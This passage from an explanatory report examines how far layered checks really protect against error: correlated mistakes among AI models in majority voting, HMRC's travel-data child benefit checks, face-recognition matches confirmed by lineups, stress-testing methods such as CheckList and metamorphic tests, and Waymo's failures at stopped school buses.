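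Changing the tool or the language often made no difference. In 87 pairs, programs written with different agent tools failed on exactly the same cases. The most common fault was in the geometry. The programs had to test whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle through all three points, even though some triangles fit inside a smaller one. The task dates from the 1980s, so the models may have learned from the same published solutions, which would make their programs more alike than programs for a new task.

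Majority voting still reduced failures. The 17,296 possible trios averaged 131 failures per million cases, compared with 387 for a single program. But the one bad program accounts for 218 of those 387, so most of the improvement comes from outvoting it. More testing would also have found that program. A program that fails on 1% of cases has about a one-in-eight chance of passing 200 random tests and almost no chance of passing 1,000.

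Of the 48 single programs, 27 never failed, so a vote could not have improved on them. Voting mainly protected against choosing a bad program by chance. The worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 times for the worst single program.

Nogueira and colleagues used a wider range of tasks, 224 competition-style programming problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, from three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and put the rest into groups of three or five. They counted a group as correct on a problem only if its majority vote passed every test. Single programs were correct 88% of the time on average, groups of three 90% and groups of five 91%.

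Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much voting would have gained if the programs had failed independently. Groups of three achieved 43% of that gain and groups of five achieved 44%. When a single model had written all the programs in a group, the figures fell to 27% and 24%. Mixing programming languages helped a little, but mixing prompts hardly helped, even though one of the three prompts asked for an unconventional solution. An operator who runs one model several times with different instructions should therefore expect much less protection than if the runs failed independently.

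On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain, compared with 72% on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. The calculation of chance treats all tests within each group as equally hard, so part of this overlap is the effect of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same basic mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Two programs like these could look independent on one set of tests and fail together on another.

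### When does a vote help?

A vote gives the right answer when more models choose it than choose any one wrong answer. It therefore removes mistakes that only a few models make, but not those that most make. It also counts a weak model's answer as much as a strong model's.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting "does not help".

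That is too strong, because the average model scored about 75% and the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. An organisation that did not know which model was best would have gained by voting, although one that had tested the models first would have done better to use only the best one. If 15 models with these scores made their errors independently, the majority would be correct about 98% of the time, which is well above what the vote achieved.

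Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and they infer that the group as a whole knew the answers. That doesn't follow, because with four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

Operators can average numerical forecasts instead of counting votes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. If three forecasts are equally good and each pair's errors have a correlation *r*, the variance of the average's error is *r* + (1 − *r*)/3 times that of a single forecast. With *r* at 0.77, this is 0.85, and adding more models with the same correlation could not bring it below 0.77.

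However, the 0.77 correlation reflects both shared mistakes and any unpredictability in the events, because Spiro measured errors against what happened. Two people who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will make identical errors on every toss, with a correlation of 1, though neither has made a mistake. Two other results are better evidence that the models shared real mistakes. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove a bias that every model has. The human forecasters on Metaculus also did much better on the same questions, with a mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. The events were therefore more predictable than the models' forecasts suggested, although the people may have seen news that the models lacked.

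Some designers still assume that models make independent errors. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the AI company Lyzr, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) propose breaking a job into small steps and having several models vote on each one. They calculate that five models, each wrong 5% of the time, would together be wrong only 0.11% of the time, and that up to 13 models would bring errors down to 3.4 per million. They do consider correlated errors, but these figures assume independence. They justify this assumption by noting that each run uses a different random seed and sampling temperature, settings that vary a model's output. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, repeated samples from one model gave only about a quarter of the gain expected if errors were independent.

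A simple calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that on a fraction *c* of cases, something leads all the models to give the same answer, which is wrong as often as a single model's would be. On the other cases they err independently. The correlation between any two models' errors is then also *c*, and

error rate of the vote = *c* × error rate of one model + (1 − *c*) × error rate of an independent vote

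The table applies this to models that are each wrong 5% of the time.

| Correlation between errors | Five models vote | Thirteen models vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 0.60% | 0.50% |
| 0.3 | 1.58% | 1.50% |
| 0.99 | 4.95% | 4.95% |

Extra voters shrink only the second term, so the error rate cannot fall below *c* times that of a single model. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a vote of five wrong about five times as often as it would be if the models erred independently, and at 0.99 voting barely reduces errors at all. These models could reach 3.4 errors per million only if the shared cause affected no more than about one case in 15,000.

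An operator can improve the odds by choosing models that make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou looked for a way to identify such models without testing every pair on the task itself. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink one model's answer together with another's. Texts that share more patterns compress better together. After they removed the effect of using similar characters, models whose answers had less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The excess agreement was about half as large for the most different fifth of pairs as for the most similar pairs. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not help predict it. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether voting works better with pairs chosen this way.

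Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of models can matter considerably. The two models whose failures overlapped least, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain from voting in groups of three and 0.69 in groups of five, compared with averages of 0.43 and 0.44. But a combination that gains more from voting is not necessarily the most reliable option. The most reliable pair in the experiment, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, was correct 97% of the time, while GPT-OSS alone was correct 98% of the time.

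## When does a second data source count as independent evidence?

Two AI models often make the same mistakes, so an organisation may learn more by checking a system's output against different data than by asking a second model. The benefits agency could compare a flagged claim with tax records, ask for bank statements or phone the employer. These checks are less useful if the second source could be wrong for the same reason as the first.

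### How much a second source adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. Of the agency's 100,000 claims, 2,000 are improper and 98,000 are proper, so the odds that a claim is improper are 1 to 49. Evidence changes those odds by a factor called its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is improper) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is proper)

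odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The screener flags 80% of improper claims and 5% of proper ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 16. It raises the odds that a claim is improper to 16 to 49, the same ratio as the 1,600 correct flags to 4,900 wrong ones that the agency started with.

Suppose the agency now checks every flag against a second source, which clears 80% of the wrong flags and upholds 90% of the right ones. The likelihood ratio of an upheld flag is 90% ÷ 20%, or 4.5, which raises the odds that the flag is right to 72 to 49. Now suppose half of the wrong flags come from an error that both sources share, such as a wage the employer misreported to everyone. The second source repeats the error and upholds all 2,450 of those flags. It still clears 80% of the other 2,450, which leaves 490.

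| | Right flags left | Wrong flags left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener alone | 1,600 | 4,900 | 75% |
| Second source, no shared errors | 1,440 | 980 | 40% |
| Second source, half the wrong flags shared | 1,440 | 2,940 | 67% |

With the shared error, the second source upholds 60% of wrong flags instead of 20%, and its likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to 1.5. In both cases, because it can cancel flags, it also clears 160 improper claims that the screener had caught. A check that can only raise objections cannot add misses in this way.

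Multiplying the two likelihood ratios is correct only if the sources err independently given the truth. Among proper claims, the second source must be equally likely to be wrong about those the screener flagged and those it did not, and the same must hold among improper claims.

An agency could easily overlook the problem if it tested the second source on a random sample of all proper claims, because the shared errors would make up only 2.5% of the sample. The source would appear to be wrong about 22% of proper claims, which suggests a likelihood ratio of about 4.1, but the ratio on flagged claims is 1.5. The test would overstate the ratio on flagged claims by a factor of about 2.7, which is also the dependence factor for the two sources' errors on proper claims.

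### How to check that two sources are independent

The agency can start by tracing each source back to the person or device that first recorded the fact. Tax records and the benefits database may belong to different departments but both contain a figure that an employer typed once. A bank statement shows the money that arrived, so a typing mistake in the employer's figure can't affect it.

The agency should then look for anything the sources share, such as a supplier or an identifier. Databases usually identify people by name, date of birth or a national number. If the agency has the wrong number for a claimant, every source it searches with that number will return records for the same wrong person, and those records will agree. Two data brokers may also have bought their records from the same credit bureau.

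Finally, the agency can measure how often the two sources share errors by testing the second source on flags that investigators have shown to be wrong. If the second source errs independently and is wrong about a fifth of proper claims, it should confirm about 40 of 200 such flags, give or take 6 by chance. If half of the wrong flags come from an error both sources share, it will confirm about 120. A fairly small sample is therefore enough to expose a serious problem, including one that nobody thought to look for, but it will not reveal a shared cause that has not yet produced an error.

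### HMRC's child benefit checks

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but some move abroad without telling HMRC. In 2025 HMRC began a large exercise to find them, in which the Home Office searched its travel records for claimants who appeared to have been away for 12 weeks or more. The search used a matching rule, not a model trained on examples, and HMRC says that its staff, not a computer, decided to suspend payments. But the matches served the same purpose as the screener's flags, and the exercise shows what happened when HMRC dropped a second source.

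The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains why the travel records were unreliable. They came mainly from the passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so a person who cancelled a trip could appear to have left. HMRC used only flight data, so people could appear never to have returned if they flew out and came home by ferry or train, or if they flew from Northern Ireland and came back by road through the Republic of Ireland. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a mother whose record showed a flight she never checked in for because she was in hospital with sepsis.

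The Home Office had warned HMRC that the travel data could not establish where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore looked up each match in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and tax. Someone who was still earning a UK wage after supposedly leaving had probably not left. PAYE records come from employers, so a cancelled flight does not affect them. HMRC opened enquiries only on the remaining matches, and found 61% of those claimants ineligible.

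For the first full rollout, which began in August 2025, HMRC moved the PAYE check to the end of the process, so that the check came after it had suspended payments. A written answer published by UK Parliament (2025) gave the reason as streamlining. HMRC told the National Audit Office that the main reason was staffing. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not yet available, and the temporary staff who replaced them could not make the judgements the check required. Operational staff agreed the change at a workshop, and HMRC's internal auditors later found that nobody had formally assessed the risk.

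By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee that HMRC had closed about 23,700 of these cases by late July 2026. About 14,400 of the claimants were eligible and 9,300 were not, so roughly 61% of the families had lost payments they were entitled to, at least for a time. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants (90%) were eligible. These totals are not exact, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible, and let others confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.

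The missing PAYE check accounts for only part of the damage. HMRC brought back a simplified version in late October and used it to restore 5,327 payments. The National Audit Office compared the outcomes as of April 2026.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the PAYE check | 527 | 5,327 |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 | 8,829 |
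| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 |

If HMRC had run the PAYE check first, it could have spared about 5,300 families, but some 8,800 other eligible families would still have lost payments for a while. In the pilot, the check reduced the share of matches that were wrong only from 46% to 39%. Even if everyone it removed was eligible, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 would explain that change. PAYE was an independent source but a weak one, because it does not cover self-employed people and cannot clear a parent who has no paid job.

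Detecting some of the other errors did not require a second source. The Home Office's matching covered absences over the previous five years, instead of the 12 months used in the pilot, and HMRC did not notice until the rollout had begun. As a result, some parents came under suspicion because of an absence that had ended before their child was born. HMRC could have caught these cases by comparing the date the absence ended with the child's date of birth.

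HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 and put the PAYE check back at the start. It added ferry and rail records, excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to the Republic, and gave claimants a month to reply before suspending anything. The ferry and rail records fill a gap in the travel data, but they also include people who booked but never travelled. Marks reports that almost half of the first 650 or so claimants whose cases HMRC closed were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. This share may well change, because HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by then and ineligible cases can take longer to close. In the first rollout, only 8% of the claimants whose cases had closed by November were ineligible.

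### Why a lineup may not confirm a face match

Police face recognition software compares a photograph of a suspect with a database and returns the faces that look most similar. If the culprit is not in the database, every face returned belongs to someone else, and some may closely resemble the culprit. A detective may then put one of these faces in a lineup with "fillers", photographs of people known to be innocent, and show the lineup to a witness. If the witness picks the same face as the software, the detective appears to have two sources.

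When face recognition software finds a suspect and a witness then identifies them, both may have responded to the same resemblance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If police found the suspect through a number plate, an innocent suspect has no particular reason to look like the culprit, and the witness might pick them 10% of the time. The identification then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the software found the suspect, an innocent suspect will look like the culprit, and the witness might pick them 40% of the time. The ratio is then 1.5, although the witness's memory is no worse.

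The choice of fillers can make this worse. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented several people arrested after false matches, argues that police choose fillers who resemble the suspect rather than the culprit. The suspect, whom the software flagged for resembling the culprit, may therefore look more like the culprit than any of the fillers do.

In an experiment that supports a related concern, Elphick, Philpot and colleagues (2021), in *Digital Detectives*, showed 285 people a video of a mock crime. Some of them then looked at a mock social media site that included either the culprit or a lookalike, and the researchers found that this made them less accurate in a later lineup. However, those participants had seen a face online before the lineup, and a witness may first see the software's lookalike in the lineup itself.

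Detroit now has rules that address the problem directly. Its police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The city agreed in 2024 to pay him $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, and to change its procedures. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) sets out the main terms:

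- Police may not hold a lineup on the strength of a face match alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime.
- A face match and a lineup identification together are never enough for an arrest warrant. A detective must document other evidence and get two supervisors to approve the request.
- The lineup may not use the same photograph that the software found. The witness must see one photograph at a time and may not learn that the software picked anyone.
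- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to get a warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. It is hard to tell how well the agreement works. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, list 14 people whom US police wrongly arrested after false matches, and the latest Detroit arrest on the list was in February 2023. But such cases can take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams, the most recent addition, was arrested in 2021. The list also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it doesn't include how many searches police ran or how many led to the right person.

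Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, attribute at least seven of the arrests to lineups that included the software's match. In one of these cases, police in the St. Louis area arrested Christopher Gatlin on suspicion of assaulting a security guard. The guard had a brain injury and said repeatedly that he could not remember his attackers. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*, the guard first leaned towards another man in the lineup, and settled on Gatlin only after an officer encouraged him to think about complexion and clothing. Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail. A judge threw out the identification in 2024 after the defence obtained the officer's body camera recording.

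Adding witnesses does not make an identification independent if they are all shown the same lookalike. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car that turned out to be stolen. Software matched the seller to Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles away, and both the buyer and his brother then picked Richardson from a lineup. Atlanta Black Star's *I Lost Everything* (2026) reports that the sheriff's office defended the arrest by pointing out that the brothers had identified him separately. Separate identifications rule out one brother influencing the other, but the software had still chosen the face they both saw. Richardson's time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. Like PAYE records for HMRC, the time cards were independent evidence, because his employer kept them for its own purposes and his appearance had no effect on them.

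### When nobody traces the match to its origin

Police have also mistaken a single face match for several pieces of evidence. A bank investigator sent a picture of a fraudster to an email list, and someone replied with a match to Kimberlee Williams. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that software had identified her, then told police in two other counties that she was a suspect in the first county's investigation. It seemed to those two forces that another police department had grounds for suspecting her, but the suspicion came from the same search. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

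Police in West Fargo, North Dakota, ran the photograph from a fraudster's fake identity card through facial-recognition software, which matched it to Angela Lipps of Tennessee. Detectives in neighbouring Fargo wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the bank's surveillance pictures. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that bank records later supported Lipps's account that she had been in Tennessee. Part of her time in jail was for unrelated probation violations.

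A match can be correct and still lead to the wrong person. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a man who had sent pictures to an officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. The software correctly identified the person in the pictures, a supermarket manager named Nick, but the sender had taken them from the internet to impersonate him. A better algorithm or a witness who knew Nick would also have identified him. Police needed evidence about who had sent the messages, which they could not get by checking the face again.

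Courts have begun to require some corroboration. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective who had allegedly relied on a face match alone. Police had arrested Osorio over a fraudulent cheque presented in Kentucky while he was at work in Nebraska. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling does not decide whether the detective is liable. According to the complaint, the detective's department already had a policy of treating face matches only as leads, so a written rule did not prevent the arrest. Detroit's agreement also specifies what does not count as corroboration.

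### What a second source costs

A second source usually means collecting or sharing more personal data, mostly about people who have done nothing wrong. For its pilot, HMRC gave the Home Office the names, national insurance numbers, birth dates and addresses of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and opened enquiries on fewer than 2% of them. Claimants under enquiry then had to supply more evidence. In the first rollout, the form for travel to most European countries had 73 questions, and HMRC asked for bank statements and medical letters. Access also took time, as HMRC began talks with the Home Office in 2021 and did not start the pilot until 2024.

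Adding more data sources may not help either. HMRC has tested or considered border entry records, self-employment tax returns, other benefits data and credit reference data. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC has not yet found another source that reliably improves its judgements about where people live.

Two forward-facing cameras on an automated vehicle can fail together when the sun is low. Glare doesn't affect radar, so radar usually adds more protection than another camera would, though it can mistake a metal road sign or a bridge for an obstacle. A camera and a radar may still share a power supply, a clock or the software that combines their readings, and a fault in any of these could disable both. Designers must also decide in advance what the vehicle does when the sensors disagree, because it may have only a fraction of a second to act. Braking when either sensor reports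 an obstacle misses fewer real obstacles than waiting for both to agree, but it causes more unnecessary braking.

An office has more time than a car to decide which source to believe, but it needs staff who can make that judgment, and HMRC dropped its PAYE check because it lacked such staff. They must also be willing to act on what they find. Richardson's lawyer showed police his time sheets, but neither the police nor the prosecutors were satisfied, and Richardson spent nearly three months in jail.

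## What does testing on unusual cases find, and what does it miss?

Testing on unusual cases means giving the system rare, extreme or deliberately difficult inputs to find errors before anyone relies on its answers. A second data source can correct a decision only after the system has made it.

### Why a good average can hide a rare failure

Suppose 500 of the benefits agency's 100,000 claims come from people who changed their surname during the year, and the screener gets every one of them wrong. These errors lower its overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. If the agency tests the screener on 200 claims drawn at random, the sample will contain one such claim on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

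A perfect score on random tests doesn't rule out rare failures. A system that fails on a share *p* of cases passes *n* random tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A program that fails once in 1,000 cases would have an 82% chance of passing 200 random tests, the number that Knight and Leveson required in 1986.

By the rule of three, if a system passes *n* random tests without a failure, the agency can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 3/*n* of cases. This bound comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that a system with failure rate *p* passes all *n* tests, equal to 5% and solving for *p*. After 200 tests without a failure, the agency can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the agency would then need about 4,700 tests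 to make the same claim.

The bound applies only to the average over all claims. A random sample of 3,000 claims would include about 15 from people with a new surname. Even if the screener handled all 15 correctly, it could still be getting almost one in five such claims wrong. To learn more about these claims, the agency has to search for them deliberately.

### How testers find difficult cases

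One way is to work through a list of abilities that the task requires. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a method called CheckList for systems that process language. They tried it on commercial models that judge whether a piece of text is positive or negative. For each ability, such as understanding negation or recognising names, testers write up to three kinds of test:

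- **Simple cases with a known answer.** The model should rate "I didn't love the food" as negative. Google's model failed 76% of the tests built on this pattern.
- **Changes that should make no difference.** Replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline should not affect the rating, but it did in 21% of tests of Google's model.
- **Changes that should push the answer in a known direction.** Adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive. In 35% of tests with added insults of this sort, the Google model's rating became noticeably more positive.

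Testers write a sentence with blanks and a computer fills them in, so one idea can produce many cases. These models are now outdated, but the method still works for any system whose users can say what it should handle. The agency's list might include changed surnames, two jobs in one week and wages paid in arrears.

Swapping place names is an example of a metamorphic test. Testers change the input in a way that should leave the answer unchanged or change it predictably, and compare the two answers. They don't need to know the right answer for either input, so they can use any number of real, unlabelled inputs.

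Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran 561,267 metamorphic tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether a description implied that a man was performing. It correctly answered that the description left this open, since he could have been playing at home. When the researchers paraphrased the input, GPT-4 answered that he was performing.

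The models broke the expected relationship in 18% of tests on average. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview of the same work, reports rates of up to 80% for some relationships. Cho and colleagues checked 937 of the violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. False alarms occur because language is ambiguous and a supposedly harmless change sometimes alters the meaning. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, reports that between 0% and 70% of violations are false alarms, depending on the change and the task. An agency would benefit from trying each kind of change on a small sample before running it on thousands of claims.

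Cho and colleagues also reported that tests with an answer key found more faults overall, but metamorphic tests identified 11% of failures that the answer key missed. Metamorphic tests miss any error that is the same before and after the change. If the screener treats all seasonal workers as suspicious, for example, rewording their claims will not reveal it.

For a system that acts over time, such as a self-driving car, testers can have a computer search for failures in a simulator. In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls the car's surroundings, including when a child steps into the road, how hard the vehicle in front brakes and how much noise the sensors pick up. The program gains points when the car crashes or breaks a rule and loses points for each improbable event it introduces. Over many runs, it learns which sequences of fairly ordinary events end in failure.

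Suppose a simulator search finds two ways to make a car pass a stopped school bus. One requires five unrelated coincidences, each with a probability of one in ten, so together they have a probability of one in 100,000. The other requires only a van parked behind the bus, which happens one time in 200. The second scores much higher because it is more likely, and engineers would want to fix it first. But the search can only find failures that the simulator can represent. If every simulated bus folds its stop arm away within ten seconds, the search can't reveal that the car drives on after waiting twenty seconds, even with the arm still out.

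People can also try to make the system err. A caseworker might invent a claim from a grandmother who took in two children halfway through the month and whose employer pays her late. If the screener handles it correctly, the caseworker changes one detail and tries again. Such testing draws on experience that no list or simulator contains, but the results depend heavily on who does it and how. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' user studies, people who had CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. In another, the team behind a commercial model used CheckList and found new bugs, even though the model was already extensively tested and in use by customers.

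AI agents can now write difficult cases too. In a 2026 experiment, Nogueira and colleagues had one agent write scripts that produced random, extreme and adversarial inputs to test programs, while another checked that the inputs obeyed the rules of the problem. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about twenty edge cases. About a third of the programs that had passed three basic tests failed at least one of the others. The researchers chose problems for their middling difficulty, so the proportion would differ for easier or harder ones, but the result shows that passing a few basic tests is weak evidence that a program is correct.

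### From hard cases to a failure rate

A test made of hard cases can prove that a fault exists, but it can't by itself show how often the fault will matter, because the testers chose the cases for their difficulty. Google's model failed 76% of one set of negation tests, but that doesn't mean it misjudged 76% of its customers' sentences containing negation.

Importance sampling can recover the real rate if the testers know how common each kind of case is. They weight each test by how often that kind of case occurs in real use, divided by how often it occurs in the test:

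estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of the failed tests) ÷ (number of tests)

Suppose 1% of real claims are unusual in some way the agency can define, and it deliberately makes them half of a 1,000-claim test.

| | Share of real claims | Claims tested | Failures | Weight per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual claims | 1% | 500 | 100 | 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 |
| Ordinary claims | 99% | 500 | 1 | 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98 |

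The screener failed on 10.1% of the test claims, but the weighted estimate of its failure rate is (100 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.4%. A random test of the same size would have contained only about ten unusual claims and two failures among them, too few for a reliable estimate. Testing 500 unusual claims gives the agency a good estimate of how much they contribute to the total. But about half of the total depends on a single failure among the ordinary claims, so the agency should test more of those before relying on it.

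The weights are only as accurate as the agency's knowledge of how common each kind of claim is. If unusual claims make up 3% of the real mix instead of 1%, their contribution to the estimate triples. A case invented to trick the system usually has no known frequency, so a failure on it is a reason to repair something but can't be included in an estimate. If the test omits a kind of claim, weighting can't account for failures on it.

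Layers of control may also be less independent on hard cases. The programs that Nogueira and colleagues tested failed together more on edge cases than on ordinary inputs, but the researchers' measure of overlap exaggerates the difference. It averaged 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, but it grows with the square root of the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary inputs. Converted into correlations, the figures are roughly 0.68 and 0.77, so the programs' failures were already closely aligned on ordinary inputs. An agency that measures two checks together only on typical claims may therefore slightly underestimate how closely their failures align on difficult ones.

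### Models with equal scores can fail differently

Suppose nearly all the seasonal workers in the agency's old files lived on the coast. A model could learn to recognise them by their jobs or by their postcodes, and it would score equally well either way on a test taken from the same files. The difference would appear only when a seasonal worker applied from an inland town. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification. Several models do equally well on the training data and the test, and which one the developers get may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training.

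Ribeiro and colleagues' results show how large such differences can be. They tested how well two models, BERT and RoBERTa, could tell whether two questions mean the same thing. On the standard test, BERT was right 91.1% of the time and RoBERTa 91.3%.

| What the model had to recognise | BERT failed | RoBERTa failed |
|---|---|---|
| Life "before becoming" an agent differs from life "after becoming" one | 100% | 0% |
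| Eating "after 10pm" differs from eating "before 10pm" | 98% | 34% |
| Being an adviser differs from having been one | 62% | 97% |
| "More optimistic" means the same as "less pessimistic" | 69% | 100% |

Neither model is better throughout, and nobody could have predicted these results from the two scores. This comparison is less controlled than training one model twice, because BERT and RoBERTa also learned from different text before they were trained for this task. But an organisation choosing between two products faces much the same comparison. If the products tie on the standard test, it can choose better by comparing their results on unusual cases.

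Underspecification also means that test results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. If the agency retrains its screener on a new year of claims, the new model may score the same as the old one and still fail on cases that the old one handled. The agency therefore has to repeat its unusual-case tests with every new version.

### How Waymo's cars came to pass stopped school buses

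An update to Waymo's self-driving system led to a failure of this kind in 2025, although the cause was a design change rather than chance in training. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to the students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

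Waymo had also found the problem, and its account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its monitoring detected what the company later identified as the first case, also on 22 September, and in October its engineers investigated why such events were becoming more frequent. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and drive on.

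A stopped school bus is an ordinary test case, but testing can easily miss a failure that happens only sometimes. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all within about seven weeks. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as putting the number of school bus encounters at "thousands" a week. If that meant 2,000, the cars received about one citation for every 1,200 encounters. The true failure rate was presumably higher, because not every violation leads to a citation. But if the cars failed only as often as they were cited, a test of 200 random encounters would have missed the fault about 84% of the time.

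Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they would no longer prioritize moving out of the way over staying stopped. The update had passed the company's own validation. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, then asked whether Waymo would file a recall, and it did so in December.

### Did the fix work?

The violations continued. School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record passing vehicles, and the school district's police review the recordings before issuing a citation, so the district's evidence did not depend on Waymo's software or monitoring. The district had documented 19 violations by 20 November, and CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports a twentieth citation by 1 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing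 school buses* lists four more violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24.

Violations fell from about 1.5 a week (19 in the roughly 13 weeks before the update was complete) to 0.6 a week (five in the next eight weeks). However, schools were closed for some of those eight weeks, and with so few cases the rest of the difference could be luck. An assistant chief of the district's police pointed out that about 98% of drivers who received a citation did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with those drivers is unfair, because a whole fleet meets far more school buses than one driver does. But Waymo can correct every car at once, so it is reasonable to expect it to stop repeating a violation.

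Some of the violations may have had other causes. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the August software, fewer than Austin alone had recorded. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 to January 2026, a period that began before the August release. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, explains one incident in detail. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers passed the same bus. A test of the driving software alone would not have revealed this failure, because the remote assistant made the error.

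In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. It said that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. That could be true even if the fix made incidents less frequent, because the period after it was much longer than the few weeks between the wide release of the faulty software and its repair. For example, if there had been 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 15 in the following year, the monthly rate would have fallen by three quarters. The real numbers are not public, because NHTSA marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

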